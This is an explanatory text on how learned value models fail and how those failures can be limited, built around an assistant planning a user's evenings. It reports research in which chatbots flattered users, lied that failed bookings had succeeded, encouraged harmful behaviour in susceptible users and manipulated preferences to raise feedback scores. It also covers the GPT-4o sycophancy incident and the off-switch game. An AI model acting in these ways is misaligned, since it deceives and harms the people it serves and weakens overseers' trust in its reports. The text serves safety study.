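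A more general theorem covers a world without chance, in which the person has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the change allows a higher long-run average reward than is possible without it, every optimal policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough. This is because making the change loses a limited amount of reward, while the benefit recurs at every later step.

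Suppose the assistant could lower Ana's standards with a few dreary weeks that reduce her total score by 10 points, and that every later evening would then score 0.05 higher. Her total score would rise overall if more than 200 evenings remained afterwards. The sailing club in an earlier example had a similar threshold, but there r̂ overrated the club. Here every score can exactly match Ana's feelings at the time. By this standard ε and her regret are both zero, although Ana might have been appalled by the plan when she first switched the assistant on.

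#### Earlier preferences

Another standard scores the whole sequence by the preferences the person had at the start. An assistant roughly follows this standard if it uses an r̂ fitted to sixty evenings and never updates it. Ana's later reactions don't affect the score, so the assistant gains nothing directly by making her easier to please.

The system may, however, prevent a person from changing his mind. If Bob is already a believer when the developers fit the value model, the system's best policy is to keep him a believer and to win him back if he begins to doubt. Refitting the model from time to time may not help, because a believer will ask for more of what the system already gives him.

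Acting on someone's earlier preferences can also lead him to reject them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant encourages him and he succeeds, but he then dislikes the life and scores it at −10 per step. An assistant that follows his original ambition will keep him writing anyway.

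#### Later preferences

People often understand an experience better afterwards, which is a reason to score everything by their final preferences. But this standard gives a system even more reason to influence people. Once converted, Bob gives +100 to the step that converted him, so the system gains from converting him even if there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can then win their approval by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

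#### Five other standards

Carroll and colleagues also consider five less obvious standards, listed here as they would apply to Ana.

| Standard | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The preferences she would have developed without the assistant | Gives no credit for improving on them, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Her present preferences, but without altering how they would have developed | May leave the assistant almost nothing to do |
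| Her present preferences, one evening at a time | Ignores delayed harm and makes the assistant less capable |
| One set of preferences that somebody considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change her |
| Only policies that every Ana she could become rates at least as highly as doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only such policy |

Considering one evening at a time rules out plans such as the dreary weeks, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait, for example, raises engagement today but makes people trust later recommendations less, so a recommender that plans only one step ahead will keep showing it. A recommender that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

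They conclude that all eight standards either reward undesirable influence in some cases or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are small and invented, so they show that each standard can fail but not how often it would. The last standard in the table looks more promising for Ana than for Bob, because it is clear what happens in her case if the assistant does nothing, which is that she plans her own evenings. The assistant can book the choir if both the January Ana and the December Ana are glad of it, but it can't book a run of parties that only the December Ana would want. However, if even one possible Ana hated singing, the assistant might not be able to book the choir either.

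### Evidence from simulated users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested whether a system would change people's tastes if it gained by doing so. The simulated users chose items from a list and gradually adopted tastes they expected the recommendations to satisfy. Some tastes made users' choices more predictable, which let the system get more engagement.

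The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step, another to maximise it over a whole run, and a third to do the same as the second but with a penalty for shifts in taste. They then scored the items users chose by three sets of tastes, including the tastes users would have developed under random recommendations.

| Tastes used for scoring | Next step only | Whole run | Whole run with penalty |
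|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Planning over the whole run raised engagement by 31%, but the chosen items had slightly negative value when judged by the users' initial tastes. The recommender that looked only one step ahead moved tastes in the same direction, though less strongly, so a system can shape tastes without planning to. The penalty reduced engagement by 30% and greatly improved the other two scores, which is unsurprising because it was based on them. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which shifting tastes would be rewarded, so the experiment shows that training can find such a strategy, but not how often real recommenders have the opportunity to use it.

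A system can also do a person more harm over time without changing her. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates a recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos each day. Some features of a video match the viewer's preferences, and others exploit weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. Both the preferences and the weaknesses stay fixed.

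A recommender that knew everything about the viewers got them to finish 77% of its videos, compared with about 46% for one that always picked the video they would most enjoy. But the first recommender's choices were worth about −2.4 to the viewer, against +3 for the second's, on a scale where spending the time on something else was worth 0. A recommender that started out knowing only the viewers' preferences did less damage at first, but its choices got worse for them as it learned their weaknesses. So if Ana's evenings get worse over the year, that alone doesn't prove that her tastes have changed.

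#### Chatbots that single out susceptible users

Language models can learn this kind of exploitation from users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with an 8-billion-parameter chatbot that already had safety training. Another language model played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of its conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth.

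Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated therapy clients wanted approval for taking drugs or stealing, the chatbot learned to encourage them. It also told users that a failed booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and gave worse ratings if it admitted one.

In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then repeated the therapy test with a mixture of users, most of whom preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour almost exclusively in them. It could identify them from a description of the user's character or from an arbitrary clue. When the researchers made susceptible users like red and the others like blue, the chatbot learned to tell them apart by colour preference.

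In another version, both kinds of user started with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only through conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. The chatbot evidently harmed some of the other users by trying to identify the susceptible ones.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training, including when 2% of users were susceptible. An average over all users can hide a serious failure for a few, much as the average error over Ana's recorded evenings hid the one kind of party that r̂ badly overrated.

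Williams and colleagues also found the behaviour hard to remove. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to discard harmful conversations before training worked better, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of booking.

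Most of this behavior exploits faulty ratings rather than changing what users value, which is why Williams and colleagues call it "feedback gaming". One of their tests comes closer to making users easier to please. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks so that more users would go ahead. The researchers acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

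The experiments also provide little evidence about long sequences. The main conversations had only one or two turns, and in exploratory tests with up to ten turns, the training was unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. Williams and colleagues expect that better training methods for long conversations would make manipulation more effective, but they haven't shown this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

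OpenAI had a related problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory did so in general.

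The tests before release had mostly gone well, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update based on the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor check, because the training had rewarded the model for winning the same kind of approval. Refitting r̂ to Ana's latest reactions has a similar weakness.

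OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, adds that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, but the update was in use for only a few days, and neither account measures any lasting effect on users. The episode is good evidence that developers can go wrong by optimising for approval, but it doesn't show that the flattery changed what anyone wanted.

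### Do people's preferences actually change?

Experiments suggest that using an AI can affect what people later want from one. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice immediately after the conversation, so the shift may have been brief. Testing whether such a shift lasts takes a longer study, such as the experiment the same researchers designed with OpenAI, in which people talked to an AI every day for a month about randomly assigned kinds of topics.

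An AI's effect on a person's feelings seems to depend on repeated use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly an AI tried to form a relationship with its users, and treated saying goodbye to the AI as a sign of attachment. This variation affected how often people said goodbye only when they used the AI repeatedly, and moderately relationship-seeking versions got the most goodbyes. The study found no effect a month after a single exposure. A short trial of Ana's assistant could therefore miss changes that build up over many evenings.

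The researchers worry that repeated use could create a self-reinforcing cycle in which an AI increases people's demand for the kind of AI they already have, much as Ana's taste for exciting evenings grew. The cycle would be complete only if developers trained the next version on the preferences that the last one had altered, and neither study tested that step.

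## Which methods limit the growth of errors, and what do they cost?

In DAgger, an expert says what they would do in the situations that a copy reaches. The counterpart for a value model is to have Ana rate the evenings the assistant arranges, and to refit r̂ regularly to all her ratings, old and new. Her ratings then cover the situations the assistant creates. They also concentrate on r̂'s most harmful errors, because the assistant books the activities that r̂ overrates.

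When r̂ was frozen, Ana lost 58 points a year to the party that was worth 0 but scored 1. If three bad ratings are enough to bring the party's score below that of choir practice, she loses only 2.4 points (3 × 0.8), however long the assistant stays in charge. But she loses that much on each kind of evening that r̂ overrates, so with 30 kinds she would lose 72 points before the assistant had finished trying them. These ratings also can't correct the score of an activity that r̂ underrates, such as the choir practice that the assistant never booked.

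Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much repeated updates help a language model. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human judge. In each of four rounds, the current chatbot answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the judge picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then fitted a new, much smaller reward model and trained the chatbot on its scores. After one round, the true score collapsed and turned negative once the divergence passed about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive even beyond that point. The gains shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every version they tried.

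Two details of the procedure made a large difference. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones, and restarting the chatbot from its original version each round was safer than continuing from the previous round's version. When training continued from a chatbot that had already over-optimised, its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

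The judge in this experiment was right by definition, so bias in its answers did not cause the levelling off. Ana's ratings are biased, collecting more of them reinforces the biases, and after months of parties they reflect changed tastes. Each chatbot answer was also independent of the others. Developers can restart Ana's assistant from its original policy, but that would not undo a lasting quarrel between her and her friends.

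### Asking before anything happens

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed asking about situations before the agent gets into them. Their method, called ReQueST, first learns to predict how the world responds to actions. It uses these predictions to invent sequences of events, asks the user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and fits a value model to the labels. It searches for four kinds of sequence:

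- those on which several value models, trained from different random starting points, disagree most;
- those with the highest predicted scores, which may be overrated;
- those with the lowest predicted scores, to add examples of danger to the data;
- those least like anything the user has already labelled.

If every recorded choir practice fell on a Tuesday, for example, one value model might reward singing and another might reward Tuesdays. Both would give the same scores to every recorded evening but different scores to singing on a Thursday, so asking Ana about a Thursday practice would distinguish them. She can answer even if the assistant would never have booked that practice.

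In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap near the opposite corner. It started by the goal in training and near the trap in the final test. Agents that learned only from situations they had reached in training never learned about the trap, and failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's value model classified every unsafe position as unsafe, and its agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues chose the starting points so that ordinary questions would miss the trap. But ReQueST also did better in a car-racing game with the same starting conditions in training and testing, mostly because its questions covered a wider variety of situations.

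Questions about unrealistic sequences can be informative but hard to answer. ReQueST worked best in the car game when its invented sequences were realistic, but in the trap task it needed sequences with impossible jumps across the square. In all these experiments, the users were programs with access to the true score, so the results don't show how well people judge events that never happened.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the idea with people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a simulated arena, from which a network learned to predict what an agent there would see. Contractors then spent ten hours watching 700 generated clips and drawing a curve for each to show how good every moment was. The finished agent collected an average of two of the arena's three apples. In a version with a cliff edge, this procedure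 led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than standard reinforcement learning, and the contractors caused most of the remaining falls.

Most of the work therefore went into learning how the arena behaves. Learning what people wanted in it took only a sixteenth as much. Ana's assistant would need a similar model of the effects of a quarrel or a month of parties, but her social life is much harder to simulate than an arena with three apples.

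The experiment also showed the confusion of means with ends. The contractors' curves rose as the agent approached an apple, so the best policy under the learned scores was to walk up to an apple and stand there, much as the choir assistant stayed at rehearsals. Rahtz and colleagues prevented this with a hand-written bonus, which the agent earned when it ate a nearby apple and the apple suddenly disappeared.

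Hypothetical questions are better where a mistake would be irreversible, because Ana can answer them without living through it first. But her answers are forecasts of her own feelings, and people often mispredict what they will enjoy. If she wrongly expects to love networking parties, asking her in advance will build that mistake into r̂, whereas ratings of real evenings would correct it. An assistant could sensibly use hypothetical questions to rule out plans that might do lasting harm, and ordinary ratings for everything else.

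### Pessimistic scores

Instead of collecting more data, developers can make the assistant wary of scores that rest on little evidence. Let r_low be a cautious score that never exceeds the true value, and let J_low be the total over the year under that score. If the assistant's policy π̂ maximises J_low, then:

1. J_low(π*) ≤ J_low(π̂), because no policy has a higher cautious total than π̂.
2. J_low(π̂) ≤ J(π̂), because the cautious score never overrates an evening.

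Therefore, J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − J_low(π*). The regret is at most the total by which r_low underrates the evenings of the best policy. This bound doesn't depend on the coverage ratio of the assistant's own policy, which could be enormous in the earlier bound. If Marta had picked sixty nearly ideal evenings, and r_low were within 0.05 of the truth for evenings like those, Ana could lose at most about 18 points in a year. This would hold however much r_low underrated other evenings, as long as it never overrated any.

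The drawback is that the assistant avoids anything untested. If Ana had never been to choir practice, r_low might be 0.20 for it, and the assistant would never learn that its true value is 0.80. The guarantee also requires a score that is never too high, and nobody knows how to construct one for a person's values.

One method uses an ensemble, a group of value models that score the same option. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement, measured by the variance. Suppose five models score a party at 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, and all five score choir practice at 0.80. The party wins if the scores are averaged, with 0.82, but loses if the lowest score is used, with 0.20, or if half the variance is subtracted from the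 average, with 0.77.

The experiments used ensembles of five value models, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the true scores. When the chatbot gave the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 30% over a single value model. With a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong, the improvement was up to about 75% (the paper's abstract gives 70%). Using the lowest of the five scores, or penalising disagreement among the models, eliminated over-optimisation in these tests, but using the average score did not when the labels were noisy.

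Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The two cautious methods reduced it but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty on divergence. A single value model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the true score.

Later results are less favourable. Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds and found that averaging their scores was no better than using the latest model alone. With reward models about twice as large, averaging the scores and taking the lowest one both came close to the results from pooling all the comparisons, but did not beat them. They also cite a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, who write in its subtitle that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

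The likely explanation is that the five models shared errors, since Coste and colleagues trained them all on identical data and varied only the order of the data and some random starting values. In the earlier example where the assistant picks the best of ten activities, Ana gets 1.09 an evening with a single value model and would get 1.54 with perfect knowledge. Averaging five models with independent errors of the same size raises her result to 1.40, but only to 1.13 if 80% of the error variance is common to all five.

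Every model that learns from Ana's ratings also learns the errors in them. If she smiles politely at every dinner, all five models will overrate dinners by about the same amount, and neither their lowest score nor their disagreement will reveal the error. An ensemble helps with errors from scarce or noisy data, and so mainly in unfamiliar situations, but not with a consistent bias in the evidence.

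### Shorter horizons

Having the assistant look less far ahead also limits the damage. The assistant favoured the sailing club, which r̂ scored at 1 when it was worth 0.6, only when more than 70 evenings remained. An assistant that looks just 60 evenings ahead, and replans every evening, never enrols Ana, which leaves her 79 points better off over the year. But if r̂ had been right about the club, keeping her out would have left her 59 points worse off. The limit therefore helps on average only if r̂ has more than a 43% chance of being wrong about the club.

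Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn how their world responds to actions and then plan as if they had learned it perfectly. Such an agent tends to choose plans that exploit its own forecasting errors. The paper builds on a bound that Jiang and colleagues proved in 2015. Suppose the true total discounts each step by γ, but the agent plans with a smaller discount factor γ′, which makes it more short-sighted. If scores lie between 0 and 1, its loss has two parts:

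- the value it may overlook by being short-sighted, which is at most 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ′);
- the loss from errors in its forecasts, which is proportional to 1/(1 − γ′)² and shrinks as the agent gets more data.

With γ at 0.99, lowering γ′ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the factor in the second part from 10,000 to 100. But the first part rises from 0 to 90, out of a possible total of 100. The second part also shrinks because fewer policies can be optimal for a short-sighted agent, which gives it fewer ways to fit its plan to an error.

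Like Jiang and colleagues, Arumugam and colleagues found that an intermediate γ′ worked best, in their case in random worlds with ten situations and two actions. When the agent had more data, it did best by planning further ahead. Planning as though some future actions would be random had almost the same effect as lowering γ′.

This theory treats the scores as known and concerns errors in predicting the next situation. The argument for a shorter horizon is weaker when the errors are in r̂. If the assistant plans exactly, the bound on its loss from score errors is 2ε for each evening it looks ahead. Looking one fewer evening ahead lowers the bound by 2ε, but the assistant may then overlook a full point of value. In the worst case, shortening the horizon is worthwhile only if ε exceeds 0.5, half the range of scores. The sailing club example shows that a shorter horizon can help in less extreme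 cases, but developers would need some idea of which long plans r̂ is wrong about.

Planning over a short horizon, such as one evening at a time, rules out slow schemes to change Ana's tastes, but it also leaves out real delayed effects like her tiredness after the Thursday concert.

Shortening the planning horizon doesn't always prevent the error. When the choir assistant looks two evenings ahead, another rehearsal followed by the concert scores 21, while the concert followed by an ordinary evening scores 20. The assistant postpones the concert, then repeats the comparison the next evening and postpones it again. If it looked only one evening ahead, it would hold the concert immediately, because 20 is more than 1. But this works only because r̂ scores rehearsals too high. With the correct score of −1, an assistant that looked one evening ahead would never accept an invitation to rehearse,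 so there would be no concert.

### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different kind of limit, the quantiliser, which ranks the actions a trusted policy might take by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. If Marta is the trusted policy and q is 0.1, the assistant considers the plans she might make for Ana's year, keeps the top tenth according to r̂ and picks one of those at random. When q is 1, the assistant imitates Marta, and as q approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring plan she might make.

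A quantiliser makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was under Marta, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times hers, whatever form the harm takes and however badly r̂ ranks the plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces Taylor's results, gives the example of a quantiliser with q = 0.1, whose expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted policy. It adds that no other strategy does better under the same limit on expected harm.

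Suppose that r̂'s totals for the plans Marta might make are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that they are correct except for one plan in 10,000, which r̂ overrates by 300 points. The average overrating across her plans is then 0.03 points.

| q | Average score above Marta's | Overrating, at most | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 0.06 | 7.9 |
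| 0.1 | 17.5 | 0.3 | 17.2 |
| 0.01 | 26.7 | 3 | 23.7 |
| 0.001 | 33.7 | 30 | 3.7 |

The gain from being more selective grows slowly, while the possible harm grows in proportion to 1/q. In this example the best q is near 0.01, but finding it requires knowing how often r̂ is badly wrong about Marta's plans.

The limit on each plan is stricter than a limit on divergence, which allowed an agent to make a rare disaster 1,000 times as likely with a divergence of only 0.006 nats. The limit on each plan also caps the coverage ratio. If r̂'s training data came from Marta's own choices, an assistant that quantilises over whole plans can't bring about any kind of evening more than 1/q times as often as it appeared in the data.

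*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies a similar idea without a trusted person. Its agent can stay in any state but observes false rewards in a few. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. If 100 activities have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and one is in fact worthless, the paper's formula puts the threshold at 0.9. About ten activities qualify and at most one of them is worthless, so Ana can expect at least 0.81 an evening (0.9 × 0.9). An assistant that took the highest score could spend every evening at the worthless activity. The agent that picks at random still has up to a 10% chance of doing so, because it picks only once.

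#### Where the guarantee fails

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee requires a limit on how far r̂ can underrate a plan. Suppose half of Marta's plans include regular visits to Ana's mother, which matter a great deal to Ana but don't appear in her ratings. If r̂ underrates those plans by 50 points and overrates the rest by 50, its average error over Marta's plans is zero. A quantiliser may still discard every plan with visits, and Ana would lose the visits Marta had been providing without r̂'s help. If r̂ can underrate plans without limit but overrate them only by a limited amount, the best guarantee comes from either imitating Marta or maximising r̂. If its errors have no limit in either direction, imitating Marta is the only strategy with any guarantee.

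Carey also compared quantilisers with imitators and with agents that maximised a faulty score. In one task, the faulty score rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, although the aim was to travel, and the maximiser leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely, which the true score penalised. Quantilisers beat the maximisers in all three tasks, but only the quantiliser with q at 0.01 in the hopping task did much better than the imitator. In the other two tasks, quantilisers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Scarce data may partly explain this, since the top 1% of 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

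Quantilisation also limits what the assistant can achieve. If only one in a million of Marta's plans would accomplish something Ana wants, the assistant needs a q of about one in a million to choose such a plan reliably, and the limit on harm is then a million times Marta's. The assistant also can't do anything that Marta would never do. This hardly matters for choosing evenings, but it would matter for a task that no trusted person knows how to perform.

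#### Steps or whole plans

The factor of 1/q applies to a single choice. If the assistant quantilises separately at each of T steps, a particular sequence of actions can become up to (1/q)^T times as likely. For q = 0.5 and ten steps, that factor is 1,024.

A simple case reaches this limit. Suppose Marta tosses a coin each evening to decide between a party and a night in, and that ten parties in a row would exhaust Ana. Over ten evenings, Marta's coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing ten parties. If r̂ scores parties above nights in, the top half of Marta's choices each evening is a party. An assistant that quantilises every evening with q = 1/2 is therefore certain to exhaust Ana in ten evenings. An assistant that quantilises once over complete ten-evening plans, with the same q, exhausts her with a probability of at most 2 in 1,024.

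Even a mild q gives an enormous factor over a year of separate choices. To keep the factor down to 10, q would have to be about 0.994 each evening, so the assistant could reject only the worst 0.6% of what Marta might do. Choosing among whole plans avoids this, but the assistant then needs the probability that Marta would follow each complete plan, including her reactions to events.

The factor of 1/q needn't multiply from one evening to the next if each evening's harm depends only on that evening's choice. The expected harm is then at most 1/q times Marta's on every evening, and so over the whole year. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to problems with many steps under an independence assumption for costs, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the policy. But harms that build up from one evening to the next, such as exhaustion or a lost friendship, violate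 this assumption, and they are what makes long sequences dangerous. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

### Staying uncertain and deferring to Ana

The methods so far limit what the assistant does with a value model that may be wrong. The assistant could instead represent its uncertainty about Ana's values by keeping a probability for each of many candidate value functions and updating these probabilities as she reacts. This uncertainty would give it a reason to consult her even without a rule requiring it to.

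Suppose the assistant thinks a sailing trip has a 60% chance of being worth 0.4 more to Ana than an evening at home, and a 40% chance of being worth 0.5 less. Booking the trip gains her 0.04 on average. If the assistant asks first and Ana knows what she wants, she goes only when the trip is good, which gains her 0.24. Asking is therefore worth 0.20, minus the effort of answering. Leaving that effort aside, asking is better than booking without asking as long as her answer is wrong less than 45% of the time.

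Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others analysed this argument as the "off-switch game", in which a robot decides whether to let a person switch it off. An uncertain robot that expects the person to decide well has no reason to stop her. In a long sequence of decisions, this deference could interrupt an error before it builds up. For example, Ana could cancel a third consecutive party, or insist on holding the concert after the second rehearsal.

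The assistant loses its incentive to ask as it becomes more certain. If it thought the trip had a 99% chance of being good, asking would be worth only 0.005, and it would book the trip without asking Ana. That is sensible if the 99% is justified, but the assistant calculates it from its own model of how her reactions relate to her values, and that model can also be wrong.

In the earlier example on memory, the party is truly worth 0.05 less to Ana than the walk, but her memory makes her rate it 0.20 higher on average. Suppose the assistant considers only two possibilities, that the party is 0.05 better or 0.05 worse, and assumes that her ratings have random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 but no bias. If it starts undecided, a typical set of twelve comparisons will make it 99.75% sure that the party is better. Asking her again would then seem to be worth only about 0.0001 points. More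 data makes the assistant more confident in the wrong answer because it doesn't consider that her ratings might be biased.

Developers can add the missing explanation by including in the assistant's model the possibility that Ana remembers parties as better than they were. Her ratings alone then can't show whether she enjoys the party or only remembers it fondly, so the assistant remains uncertain however many ratings it collects. That uncertainty gives it a reason to look for other kinds of evidence, such as how she feels from hour to hour. However, the developers have to think of the bias first.

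They could also give Ana a veto that the assistant must obey however confident it is. A fixed rule like this doesn't depend on r̂ or the assistant's probabilities, but it only helps if Ana notices in time that something is wrong. She may not, because she remembers the parties as the better evenings.
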